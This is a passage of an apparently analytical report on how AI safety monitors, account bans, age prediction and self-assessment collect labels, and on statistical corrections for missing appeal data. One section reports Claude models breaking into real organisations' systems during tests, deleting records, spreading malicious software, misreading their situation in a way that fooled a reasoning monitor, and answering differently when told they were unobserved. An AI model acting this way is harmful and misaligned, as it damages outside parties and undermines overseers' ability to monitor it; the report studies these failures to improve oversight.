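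Automated reviewers may also make a classifier stricter. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) asked two AI models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, to choose the better answer in the Chatbot Arena comparisons.

| Type of answer | Result | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | Won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | Lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
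| Technical refusal | Won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusal | Lost | 46% | 59% | 66% |

Both AI judges chose ethical refusals more than three times as often as users did. This is partly because the judges declared fewer ties, which also raised the win rates of technical refusals. But the judges also ruled against technical refusals much more often than users did, while the loss rate for ethical refusals stayed about the same with GPT-4o and rose less with Llama. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that developers' safety training leads models to treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour.

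If AI reviewers had the same tendency when deciding appeals, they would uphold more blocks than users think they should. The company would then have more "block" labels to train on. Some of those blocks would be correct, but the company would record the mistaken ones as confirmed correct decisions too, as Meta may have done with Camille Hanson's account. Pasch doesn't claim that either the users or the AI judges were right, and newer models may judge differently. A company could test its AI reviewer on appeals that experts had already decided, and count how often it wrongly upheld or overturned a block.

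## Monitors behind account bans and age prediction

A monitor can get a user's whole account banned, whereas a safety classifier stops a single request. Besides its Claude-based classifiers, Anthropic uses software that compares uploaded images with known child abuse material. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes this detection and user reports as the two halves of its system for the Claude.ai features that the Act covers.

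### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

The table compares the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with the July edition. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeal rate | 3.6% | 3.5% |
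| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose 25-fold. The overturn rate is still far below the 81% for Medicare Advantage and the 30% for platforms in the EU. If Anthropic's reviewers were right, most of the 398,000 appeals came from people who had broken the rules, although TSPA expects blatant offenders to appeal rarely. But the reviewers may have upheld bans too readily.

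The biology classifier in the last section got mostly "allow" labels from its appeals. Here, about nine in ten appeals would produce a label that confirms the ban. Training a monitor on all of them would do little to make it more lenient, but training it only on the reversals would still push it towards leniency, as with the biology classifier. The counts don't show whether Anthropic does either.

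Some reversals don't concern misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on which countries it serves. If Anthropic restores the account of someone it wrongly judged to be in an unsupported country, this provides no useful feedback for the malware monitor.

### Why the overturn rate might have tripled

The worst-case limits from the Medicare section are almost useless here, because they allow anything from 0.4% to 97% of the 2026 bans to have been wrong. But the change between the two periods still needs an explanation. The monitor may have made more mistakes, wrongly banned users may have become more likely to appeal, or reviewers may have changed how they decide.

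To see how each would work, suppose that 1% of bans in late 2025 were wrong and that reviewers then decided every appeal correctly. The table shows what could have happened per 100,000 bans. Each row for 2026 matches Anthropic's published rates.

| | Wrong bans | Appeals by wrongly banned users | Appeals by rightly banned users | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 (assumed) | 1,000 | 117 | 3,469 | 117 |
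| Early 2026, more wrong bans | 3,100 | 368 | 3,123 | 368 |
| Early 2026, different appellants | 1,000 | 368 | 3,123 | 368 |
| Early 2026, more lenient review | 1,000 | 117 | 3,374 | 368 |

Anthropic banned eight times as many accounts in this period, so more wrong bans would be unsurprising, because broader enforcement tends to catch more ambiguous cases. One faulty rule could have the same effect if it banned thousands of innocent people in a week and Anthropic then restored all their accounts.

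The overall appeal rate hardly moved, but the mix of people who appeal may still have changed. In this example, wrongly banned users are only 1% of all banned users, so their appeal rate could triple, from 12% to 37%, and add just 251 appeals per 100,000 bans. A small drop in appeals from everyone else would hide that increase. Clearer ban notices might cause such a change if people who know they broke the rules ignore the notices and others respond by objecting.

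With more lenient review, reviewers would be lifting about 7% of the correct bans they see. They might be giving first-time offenders a second chance or judging old cases under a newer policy. The 2025 reviewers may also have been too strict, in which case the 2026 rate is closer to the truth and the 1% in the example is too low.

Timing could also distort the rates. Anthropic counts what happened in each half-year, and it may not have decided some appeals filed in June until July. If many were still undecided at the end of June, the 10.6% is an underestimate.

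Anthropic could separate these explanations with data it already holds. Staff could review a random sample of bans from each period to estimate directly what share were wrong. To test whether review has changed, today's reviewers could judge a batch of appeals from 2025 with the original verdicts removed. If they also overturned 11% of those, the review standard has changed, and the bans may not have. Weekly counts of bans by reason would reveal a single faulty rule and show whether the mix of bans had shifted towards a kind that reviewers often reverse.

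### How ChatGPT estimates age

In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, what times of day its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, also lists the general topics the person talks about.

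If the model estimates that the owner may be a minor, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also limits depictions of self-harm and content that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards. OpenAI applies these protections by default when it is unsure of someone's age. Since August such accounts have gone automatically into a separate teen version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version as having stronger protections and more parental controls.

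An adult who is placed in the teen version can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It then gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

A date of birth from a passport would be an unusually good label because a person's age is a fact, whereas deciding whether a conversation broke a rule takes judgement. An age estimated from a selfie would be a weaker label because it is another model's prediction.

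OpenAI says that deployment helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, and that it uses what it learns to refine the model. It does not say that the training labels include verification results, which would be a skewed set.

### Which age errors come to light

When OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses features and gets a prompt to verify their age. Minors mistaken for adults have no reason to object, since they get the unrestricted version. Verification can rarely uncover this second error, because the settings page doesn't show the option to verify on accounts that OpenAI already classes as adult.

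In an invented example with 90,000 adults and 10,000 minors, the model wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors and misses 12% of the minors.

| | Accounts | Complete verification | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults flagged as minors | 4,500 | 1,800 (40%) | Adult |
| Minors flagged as minors | 8,800 | 176 (2%) | Minor |
| Minors taken for adults | 1,200 | 0 | None |
| Adults taken for adults | 85,500 | 0 | None |

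Adults make up 34% of the flagged accounts but 91% of the labels. A model trained on these labels as if they were typical of flagged accounts would flag fewer people, and the number of missed minors would probably rise above 1,200.

Verified accounts leave the prediction system, so the numbers also change when the model does not. In the example, 1,976 people verify and leave. Adults then make up only 24% of the flagged accounts still subject to prediction, and the remaining adults were unwilling or unable to verify the first time. Verifications would therefore fall sharply the next month. A company that watched only the number of verifications would conclude that its model had become more accurate, even though 2,700 adults were still in the teen version.

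Some users do seem unwilling to verify their age with a selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers ended up with teen restrictions, and quotes one Reddit user who would rather delete the account than send a selfie. Neither the article nor OpenAI's announcement or help page gives an error rate for adults. The help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

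The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age-prediction system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 a week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would be mistaken for adults, though those who gave their real age at sign-up get the protections anyway. The report predates the teen version, and the model may have improved since.

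The model could mistake almost as many adults for minors as minors for adults, even with a much lower error rate for adults. OpenAI claims over a billion weekly users, so if the model misjudged just 1% of roughly 900 million adults, 9 million would have a reason to complain. OpenAI would hear from many of them, but from almost none of the 12 million minors misjudged as adults.

Outsiders have tried to produce the missing cases. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers who behaved like young teenagers on accounts registered to adults. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens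 Risk Assessment*, the full account of the same tests, rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

This is good evidence that plainly stating an age in a chat is not enough to move an account, at least within a week. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the testers were posing as teenagers and the model's prediction also depends on when and how someone uses an account. A real 13-year-old who logs on after school every day for months might show a quite different pattern of use.

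The same tests covered a second monitor, which alerts parents when a teenager's chats suggest serious danger. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, in some cases for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. They got four alerts in total, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says the failures continued well beyond that. Parents can tell OpenAI about a false alarm, but when an alert fails to arrive, they have nothing to report and may assume that nothing is wrong.

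### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Victims of a fraud or a hacking campaign can rarely report the AI conversation behind it, so a company has to find these cases itself. Anthropic has started looking for them by asking Claude about every conversation it has just had.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which the system adds a short instruction after each answer, hidden from the user, and Claude writes a brief assessment. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude's calculations for the conversation are still in memory. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, puts the increase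 at under 2%.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with another model. A kind of fraud that both models overlook doesn't count as a miss, and agreeing with the stronger model counts as a success even when it flags a harmless chemistry lesson. The two models probably share many errors, because Claude learned the task from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose labels miss whatever it doesn't recognise. 凤凰网 reports that this model wrote the training examples and that a later stage of training rewarded Claude for giving similar priority scores.

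To test whether Claude could recognise harms that were absent from its training examples, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud and retrained the model. It still caught most of the excluded cases, including over 80% of the fraud. This is reassuring about new kinds of misuse, but the test covered only cases that the stronger model could identify.

A 1% false-positive rate also produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right. This is presumably why Anthropic doesn't act on single flags. Every night it groups them by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. Grouping helps less when the errors have a common cause. For example, a security researcher who tests software all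 day may collect dozens of wrong flags for the same reason. Anthropic addresses this with a tag that shows Claude which targets a tester is allowed to attack.

According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has since June revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 gives two cases. One business customer accounted for over 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such cases. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

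These finds prove that the older monitors had false negatives, but they don't show how many remain. They can still supply labels that appeals would not. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers.

Users can appeal a ban, but not the flag that led to it, because they don't know about the flag. The secrecy keeps attackers from learning which messages get detected. When the researchers instead used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, this cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message was blocked and reword it. Anthropic gave the same reason for hiding its restriction on AI research, but unlike that restriction, a hidden flag doesn't change the answer the user gets.

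All of this works only where a monitor is running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. A contractor who gets an answer doesn't notice a missing filter, so no complaint could have exposed the gap. Anthropic later scanned the chats, and staff read all 62 that needed a closer look, plus 30 chosen at random from chats in which people were testing the model's defences. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but 30 is a small sample. Even if 9% of those test chats had been concerning, there was about a 6% chance that the sample would include none of them. Anthropic concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

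### Agents that harm outsiders

An AI agent can harm people who have never used it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack invented targets in a closed environment, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Such a company might notice the missing records but be unable to tell that an AI agent was responsible.

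Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records and then notified the organisations affected. The search took several attempts:

1. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July.
2. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, staff discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
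3. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

If Anthropic had used the first search's results as labels, the January attack would have entered the data as harmless. The last search is much more thorough, but finding four known cases again is a limited test of it. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

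The assessment also raises a problem for any monitor that relies on a model's account of itself. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, one type that reads the model's reasoning would have missed this incident because the same reasoning misled it. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Self-assessment could fail in the same way, since the model that misread the situation would also be grading it. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

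### Approvals and dismissed alerts as labels

Coding agents create another possible source of labels. Before an agent deletes a folder or runs a downloaded program, a monitor can stop it and ask the programmer for permission. The programmer approves the action, rejects it or overrides the block. It is unclear whether any developer trains monitors on these responses, but they would be tempting to use because every alert gets an answer and nobody has to file an appeal.

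People stop reading alerts when most of them are false, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are about dangerous actions. A careful programmer might dismiss the 90 harmless ones and 1 dangerous one by mistake, so about 1% of the dismissals are wrong. Once fatigued, the same programmer reads only every fifth alert and dismisses the other 80 unread, including 8 about dangerous actions. Even if the programmer judges the remaining 20 perfectly, 8 of the 98 dismissals in the monitor's records are wrong, or about 8%.

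The usual problem with appeals is missing labels, but a programmer who approves an alert by reflex can give it a wrong one. The record doesn't show which approvals were considered. Weighting each label by its chance of appearing, as Ensign and colleagues did for patrols, wouldn't help, because every alert already has a label. Programmers also learn to ignore the kinds of alert that are most often false, so real dangers of those kinds are the most likely to be labeled harmless.

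A monitor retrained on these dismissals would stop raising most of the alerts, including the useful ones. With fewer alerts, the programmer might become more attentive again and label later ones more accurately. But the monitor would no longer raise alerts for the dangerous actions it had been trained to allow, so the programmer's attention would not help with those.

Programmers also have reasons to click "approve" because they want the task finished, and if the agent damages someone else's server, they don't suffer the harm. The company can infer from an override that the user wanted the action to go ahead, but not that the action was safe.

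A company could reduce the damage by recording how long each alert was open. If a programmer approved a 40-line command in half a second, the company could treat that label as missing, which is easier to handle than a false one. It would still have no labels for actions that the monitor allowed without showing an alert.

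## Statistical corrections for the labels already collected

Collecting new labels costs money, so a company may hope to correct its existing appeals data with statistics instead. Every such correction relies on an assumption about the people who did not appeal. An invented example in which the correct labels are known shows when these assumptions hold.

In the example, a safety classifier blocks 10,000 requests in a month, 1,800 of them wrongly. Users appeal 2,000 of the 10,000 blocks, and the reviewers never make mistakes. The last two rows of the table are alternative scenarios. With equal appeals, 32% of blocked business users and 12% of blocked free users appeal, whether or not the block was wrong. With skewed appeals, the totals are the same, but wrongly blocked users appeal more often than correctly blocked users.

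| | Business accounts | Free accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 1,200 (30%) | 600 (10%) | 1,800 (18%) |
| Appeals | 1,280 (32%) | 720 (12%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Reversals, equal appeals | 384 | 72 | 456 |
| Reversals, skewed appeals | 720 | 200 | 920 |

The company can't see the row of wrong blocks and sees only one of the two rows of reversals. Its overturn rate is 23% with equal appeals and 46% with skewed appeals.

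### Weighting each appeal

Inverse probability weighting, which Ensign and colleagues applied to police patrols, counts each labelled case as 1/π cases, where π is its propensity. The estimated error rate is

Σ(y/π) / Σ(1/π)

Both sums run over the appealed blocks, and y is 1 if the reviewer overturned the block and 0 otherwise. The company doesn't know the true propensities, so it estimates them from recorded facts, in this case the account type.

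If wrongly and rightly blocked users in each group appeal at the same rate, dividing the group's reversals by its appeal rate gives the correct error rate of 18%. The 384 business reversals become 384/0.32, or 1,200, and the 72 free reversals become 72/0.12, or 600. If wrongly blocked users appeal more often, the same calculation gives 2,250 and 1,667, for an error rate of 39%. That is closer than the raw 46% but still more than twice the correct rate, because the calculation only corrects for business users appealing more than free users.

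The method also fails where nobody appeals. Suppose the classifier blocks another 2,000 requests from automated programs that no person watches, and half of these blocks are wrong. The true error rate rises to 23%, but there are no new appeals to weight, so the estimate stays at 18% even with equal appeals.

Very low appeal rates also make the weighted estimate unreliable. If 1% of a group's blocks are appealed, each appeal stands for 100 blocks, and a few unusual appeals can dominate the result. If the company mistakenly estimates that rate as 0.5%, each appeal stands for 200. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, warn that a slightly wrong propensity model can produce large errors in the weights where propensities are close to zero.

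A company that suspects skewed appeals can at least calculate how much the skew would change its estimated error rate. The odds formula from the Medicare section turns an overturn rate into an error rate for any assumed ratio between the two appeal rates. With an overturn rate of 46%, the error rate is 30% if wrongly blocked users are twice as likely to appeal as correctly blocked users, 18% if they are four times as likely and 10% if eight times. This sensitivity analysis shows which conclusions would hold under a different ratio, but the company can't determine from the appeals which ratio is right.

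### Adding a prediction model

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts the missing answers. It averages the following quantity over all blocked requests, whether or not anyone appealed:

m(x) + (t/π(x)) × (y − m(x))

Here m(x) is the predicted chance that a block with recorded facts x was wrong, and t is 1 for an appealed block and 0 for any other. The first term is a prediction for every block, and the second uses the appealed blocks to correct those predictions.

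Suppose the company's prediction model is poor and gives every block a 20% chance of being wrong. For business users, it predicts 800 wrong blocks. With equal appeals, it predicts 256 reversals among their 1,280 appeals, but there were 384. Dividing the extra 128 by the appeal propensity of 0.32 gives 400, which raises the estimate to the correct 1,200. For free users, the same correction lowers the estimate from 1,200 to 600. If instead the predictions were right and the propensities wrong, the corrections would average zero and the estimate would still be right, so the company needs only one of its two models to be correct.

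This protection doesn't extend to skewed appeals. A prediction model trained on those appeals predicts that 56% of business blocks are wrong, because reviewers overturned 56% of the appealed ones. The weights are also wrong, because both models assume that, among accounts of the same type, appealed and unappealed blocks are equally likely to be wrong. The combined estimate is again 39%.

Two slightly wrong models can do badly even without this kind of skew. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true average of 210, where the people who answered averaged 200. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the variables that determined the answers. Both of the analyst's models looked trustworthy, and their outputs had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. Yet none of the doubly robust methods they tried beat predicting the missing values with a regression. They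 concluded that, in at least some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

### Changing how easy it is to appeal

Health researchers have a similar problem when they estimate how many people have HIV. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* describes evidence that people who have the virus and know or suspect it are more likely to decline a test. Whether a test result is missing then depends on what it would have been, as it does for labels when appeals are skewed.

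One solution is the Heckman selection model, which consists of two linked equations. Applied to appeals, they are:

- The user appeals if f(x) + b × z + u > 0.
- The block is wrong if g(x) + v > 0.

The terms f(x) and g(x) are the effects of recorded facts, and u and v are the effects of everything the company didn't record. The model lets u and v be correlated, so it can account for wrongly blocked users being more willing to appeal. The extra variable z must affect whether people appeal but have no connection with whether the block was wrong. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* uses the interviewer's identity as the extra variable, because it can predict who agrees to a test but plausibly has nothing to do with who has HIV.

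An AI company could randomly vary the visibility of its appeal option, showing some blocked users a small link and others a prominent button. The table gives hypothetical results per 10,000 blocks, and its second row is the skewed scenario from before.

| Design | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small link | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| Prominent button | 2,000 | 920 | 46% |

Only the most determined users appeal through the small link, and they are often right. With the button, less determined users also appeal, and the overturn rate falls. The Heckman model extrapolates this trend to the point where everyone appeals. Its standard form assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The numbers above come from such a distribution, with a correlation of 0.6, so the model recovers the true error rate of 18%.

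With real appeals, the company couldn't check that assumption for the 8,000 people who stay silent even when they see the button. In the example, 880 of them were wrongly blocked. If 2,400 of them had been wrongly blocked, the true error rate would be 33%, but the table would look the same and the model would still estimate 18%.

The random assignment also matters because if the company simply introduced the button in March and compared March with February, a change to the classifier in March could be the real reason for the lower overturn rate. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, which applies these models to surveys from seven African countries, recommends them as one check among several when many people decline and a plausible variable like z is available.

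### Several decision-makers

The company could also analyse the button experiment without the bell curve. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao study cases that reach different decision-makers more or less at random, such as defendants who appear before different judges. They treat the decision-maker as an instrument, and the design of the appeal button can play the same part. Their exact formula is

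error rate = Cov(D × Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where D is 1 if the case gets a label, Y is the label and Z is the decision-maker. With two button designs, this is just the number of extra reversals divided by the number of extra appeals. The prominent button produces 1,500 more appeals and 595 more reversals, so the formula gives 40%.

The 40% error rate is correct for the 1,500 people who appeal only when they see the button, but the rate for all blocked users is 18%. The two would match only if no unrecorded factor linked how much the button affects a person's decision to appeal with whether the block was wrong. Chen, Li and Mao note that random assignment alone doesn't guarantee this, and they consider it implausible in many real applications.

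Without it, they derive a range. Each design sets its own worst-case limits, as in the Medicare section, and the true error rate must fall within both sets. The prominent button gives the tighter limits here. At least the 920 overturned blocks were wrong, and at most those plus the 8,000 that nobody appealed, so the error rate is between 9% and 89%.

Even a range can help to train a model. Chen, Li and Mao took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers and hid the labels of applicants the officers turned down. A hidden factor related to repayment influenced the officers' decisions. Inverse probability weighting did about as well as no correction. Training against the worst case within the range did better, and it beat the exact formula even in a simulation designed to meet the formula's condition. Chen, Li and Mao suggest this is because the formula divides one uncertain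 estimate by another, which is often hard to do reliably.

Randomly assigning reviewers to appeals would not create such an instrument, because a reviewer gets a case only after the user has appealed, whereas a judge's decision determines whether the court ever sees the outcome. If one reviewer overturns 50% of many randomly assigned appeals and another overturns 40%, the company learns that they apply different standards, but not which of them is right or anything about users who never appealed.

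Account bans are a partial exception, because a reinstated user may or may not break the rules again. Suppose a lenient reviewer reinstates 30 of every 100 people who appeal, and 6 of them reoffend, while a strict reviewer reinstates 10, of whom 1 reoffends. By the exact formula, 25% of all appellants would reoffend if reinstated, since the 20 extra reinstatements led to 5 more people reoffending. The range is 6% to 76%. Neither the estimate nor the range covers people who didn't appeal.

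### Learning from successful appeals alone

Positive-unlabelled learning starts from a set of confirmed positives and a larger set of cases that could be either positive or negative. For blocked requests, the positives are the blocks that reviewers overturned. In its simplest form, the method assumes that every positive has the same chance c of getting a label, so that

share overturned = c × share wrong

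The formula doesn't use rejected appeals, so it still works if rightly and wrongly blocked users appeal at different rates. But the company has to know c, the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal. It might learn this from an accident. If a bug once blocked 100 harmless requests for recipes and 60 of the users appealed, then c is 60%.

With skewed appeals, reviewers overturned 18% of all business blocks, and dividing by 0.6 gives the correct wrongful-block rate of 30%. They overturned 3.3% of free-account blocks, and the same correction gives 5.6%. The true rate is 10%, but only a third of wrongly blocked free users appealed, rather than the 60% the correction assumes. The overall estimate is 15%, which is much closer to the true overall rate of 18% than the weighted estimate is.

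This success is partly luck, because the recipe users happened to appeal as often as wrongly blocked business users. People asking for recipes have nothing to fear from a reviewer, so they might appeal more readily than someone with a sensitive medical question. If they did, the method would miss many wrong blocks of medical questions. ImplicitRM has the same problem with users who like an answer but don't copy it.

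### When silence counts as a correct decision

A company might record every unappealed block as correct, as with the Medicare denials. Its estimated error rate would then be 9% with skewed appeals.

Medical datasets can contain the same mistake. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies models trained on records that count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women less often than equally ill men, a model trained on those records will underestimate women's risk and may recommend even fewer tests for them.

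Their method works in four steps:

1. Train a model of the disease on tested patients only.
2. Train another model to predict who gets a test. It can use facts such as sex or race that, by assumption, affect testing but not the disease.
3. Give each untested patient the disease model's estimated risk as a provisional label.
4. Retrain the disease model on everyone, then repeat from step 3. A penalty lowers the estimated risk of untested patients, and does so more strongly if patients like them usually get tested.

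Chang and Wiens simulated a population in which doctors tested 25% of people. One group was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested. Training a model with untested people counted as healthy gave a typical AUC of 0.657. Training only on tested people gave 0.815, slightly better than the 0.787 from their new method. But when they repeated the simulation with different patterns of disease, the worst AUC was 0.623 for training only on tested people and 0.768 for the new method. The new method also had the smallest typical difference in accuracy between the two groups.

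They then used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had received the test, so the researchers treated the records as true and simulated doctors who tested fewer patients. Their method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels.

The method assumes that the recorded facts explain who gets a label, apart from chance. This is plausible when a doctor orders the test before anyone knows the answer, but a user who appeals often knows whether the request was innocent. The method therefore suits equal appeals but not skewed ones. Because it is designed to rank cases correctly, it could help a company choose which unappealed blocks to check first, but not estimate how many are wrong. It also can't be used to learn about the automated programs, because none of their blocks gets a label.

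### Experts who agree

When no case of a certain kind has a label, a company can try to use experts' judgement instead. The rule that De-Arteaga and colleagues tested on the child maltreatment hotline treats the experts' decision as correct wherever they nearly always decide the same way. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to records where only one expert handled each case and cases weren't assigned to experts at random.

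In such records, apparent agreement can come from a single person. If one reviewer handles every appeal about explosives and rejects them all, a model will confidently predict rejection. The researchers therefore estimate how much each expert's decisions influenced the prediction. They treat a confident prediction as agreement only if it doesn't depend on one or a few people. In the hotline data, this helped a model find children whom call workers consistently considered at risk. The original model missed these children because it predicted only whether a child would be placed outside the home.

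Agreement among reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose 300 of the wrongly blocked free requests are about the safe dose of a drug that treats addiction, and the company's guidance wrongly calls such questions harmful. Every reviewer follows the guidance and upholds every block. The method would then mark all 300 blocks as correct, including those that nobody appealed, and the estimated error rate would be 15% even if the estimate for the rest were perfect.

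De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone aren't enough to tell whether experts agree because they are right. They suggest checking whether the decisions fall more heavily on some demographic groups, but describe this as a guide, not conclusive evidence. The check wouldn't catch the mistake on the drug questions if it affected all groups equally.

The method also needs expert decisions about the cases without labels, but a block that nobody appeals may never reach a human. A company could treat the classifier as the expert, but it would then train the next classifier on the current one's errors.

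### Improvements that don't depend on the missing labels

Sometimes a company can show that a new rule is better than the old one without knowing how good either is. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for two groups of people in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They compare rules by the error rate in each group and the difference in how a rule treats the groups. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another.

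If labels are missing at random and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being labeled, the frontier can be estimated exactly. Without any assumption about why labels are missing, different ways of filling them in can produce different frontiers, so the data determine only a range of possible frontiers.

But the researchers found a simple test for a rule already in use, which is to fill in every missing label with the answer that makes that rule look right. If another rule still has lower error rates in both groups and is at least as fair, it is better whatever the missing labels are, because any other way of filling them in would favour it more.

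For example, suppose a classifier blocks 500 recipe requests from each of two equally large groups, and reviewers overturn 300 of the blocks in each. Even if the other 200 blocks were all correct, allowing recipes would replace 300 errors with 200 in each group and treat the groups as equally as before. In the running example, reviewers overturned only 18% of business blocks and 3% of free ones, so the test can't justify releasing all blocked requests from either type of account.

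The guarantee applies when a wrongly allowed request counts the same as a wrongly blocked one and fairness means that each group receives a given decision at the same rate. A company that considers one dangerous answer worse than 100 unnecessary blocks would need a different calculation. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply the method to real data.

### Estimating how often people report

Reports of harm don't come from a fixed list of cases. A company knows how many requests it blocked, but not how many harmful answers it allowed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a count of AI incidents depends on how likely people are to report them, how much people use the systems, and how often use causes harm. A low count could therefore mean that harm is rare or that people seldom report it.

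Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate these for problems such as fallen trees, which residents report to their city. They use duplicate reports. The first report shows that the tree has fallen, and the speed at which others follow shows how readily people in the area report. The estimated rate is

number of further reports / time observed after the first report

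Suppose the city watches two fallen trees for 10 days each after their first reports, and receives 3 more reports about one and 1 more about the other. That makes 4 reports in 20 days, or 0.2 a day, so a fallen tree waits 5 days on average for its first report. At that rate, about 14% of trees that lie for 10 days are never reported. A single steady rate didn't match New York's reports well, so the researchers also allowed for incidents that attract no further reports.

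One study analysed 223,416 requests about street trees in New York from 2017 to 2020. After accounting for the type of problem and the state of the tree, it estimated that an average-sized hazardous tree in poor condition waited 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Less visible problems with roots, sewers or pavements waited 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others, and areas with higher incomes and more graduates tended to report faster. Data from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods.

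The method needs several people who can independently see the same problem. The researchers say it doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. A blocked request or a harmful answer in a private chat has only one witness. The method could work for harmful images that a chatbot posts in public threads, as long as the reports aren't part of an organised campaign.

### Groups that complain more than their share

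Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use complaints for the narrower purpose of finding groups that a system harms unusually often. They compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone affected. If a group makes up 10% of users and 25% of complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

A group might also be over-represented because its members complain more, so the researchers assume a limit on how much more. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its number of reports per harm is at most b times the average, then its rate of harm is at least β/b times the average.

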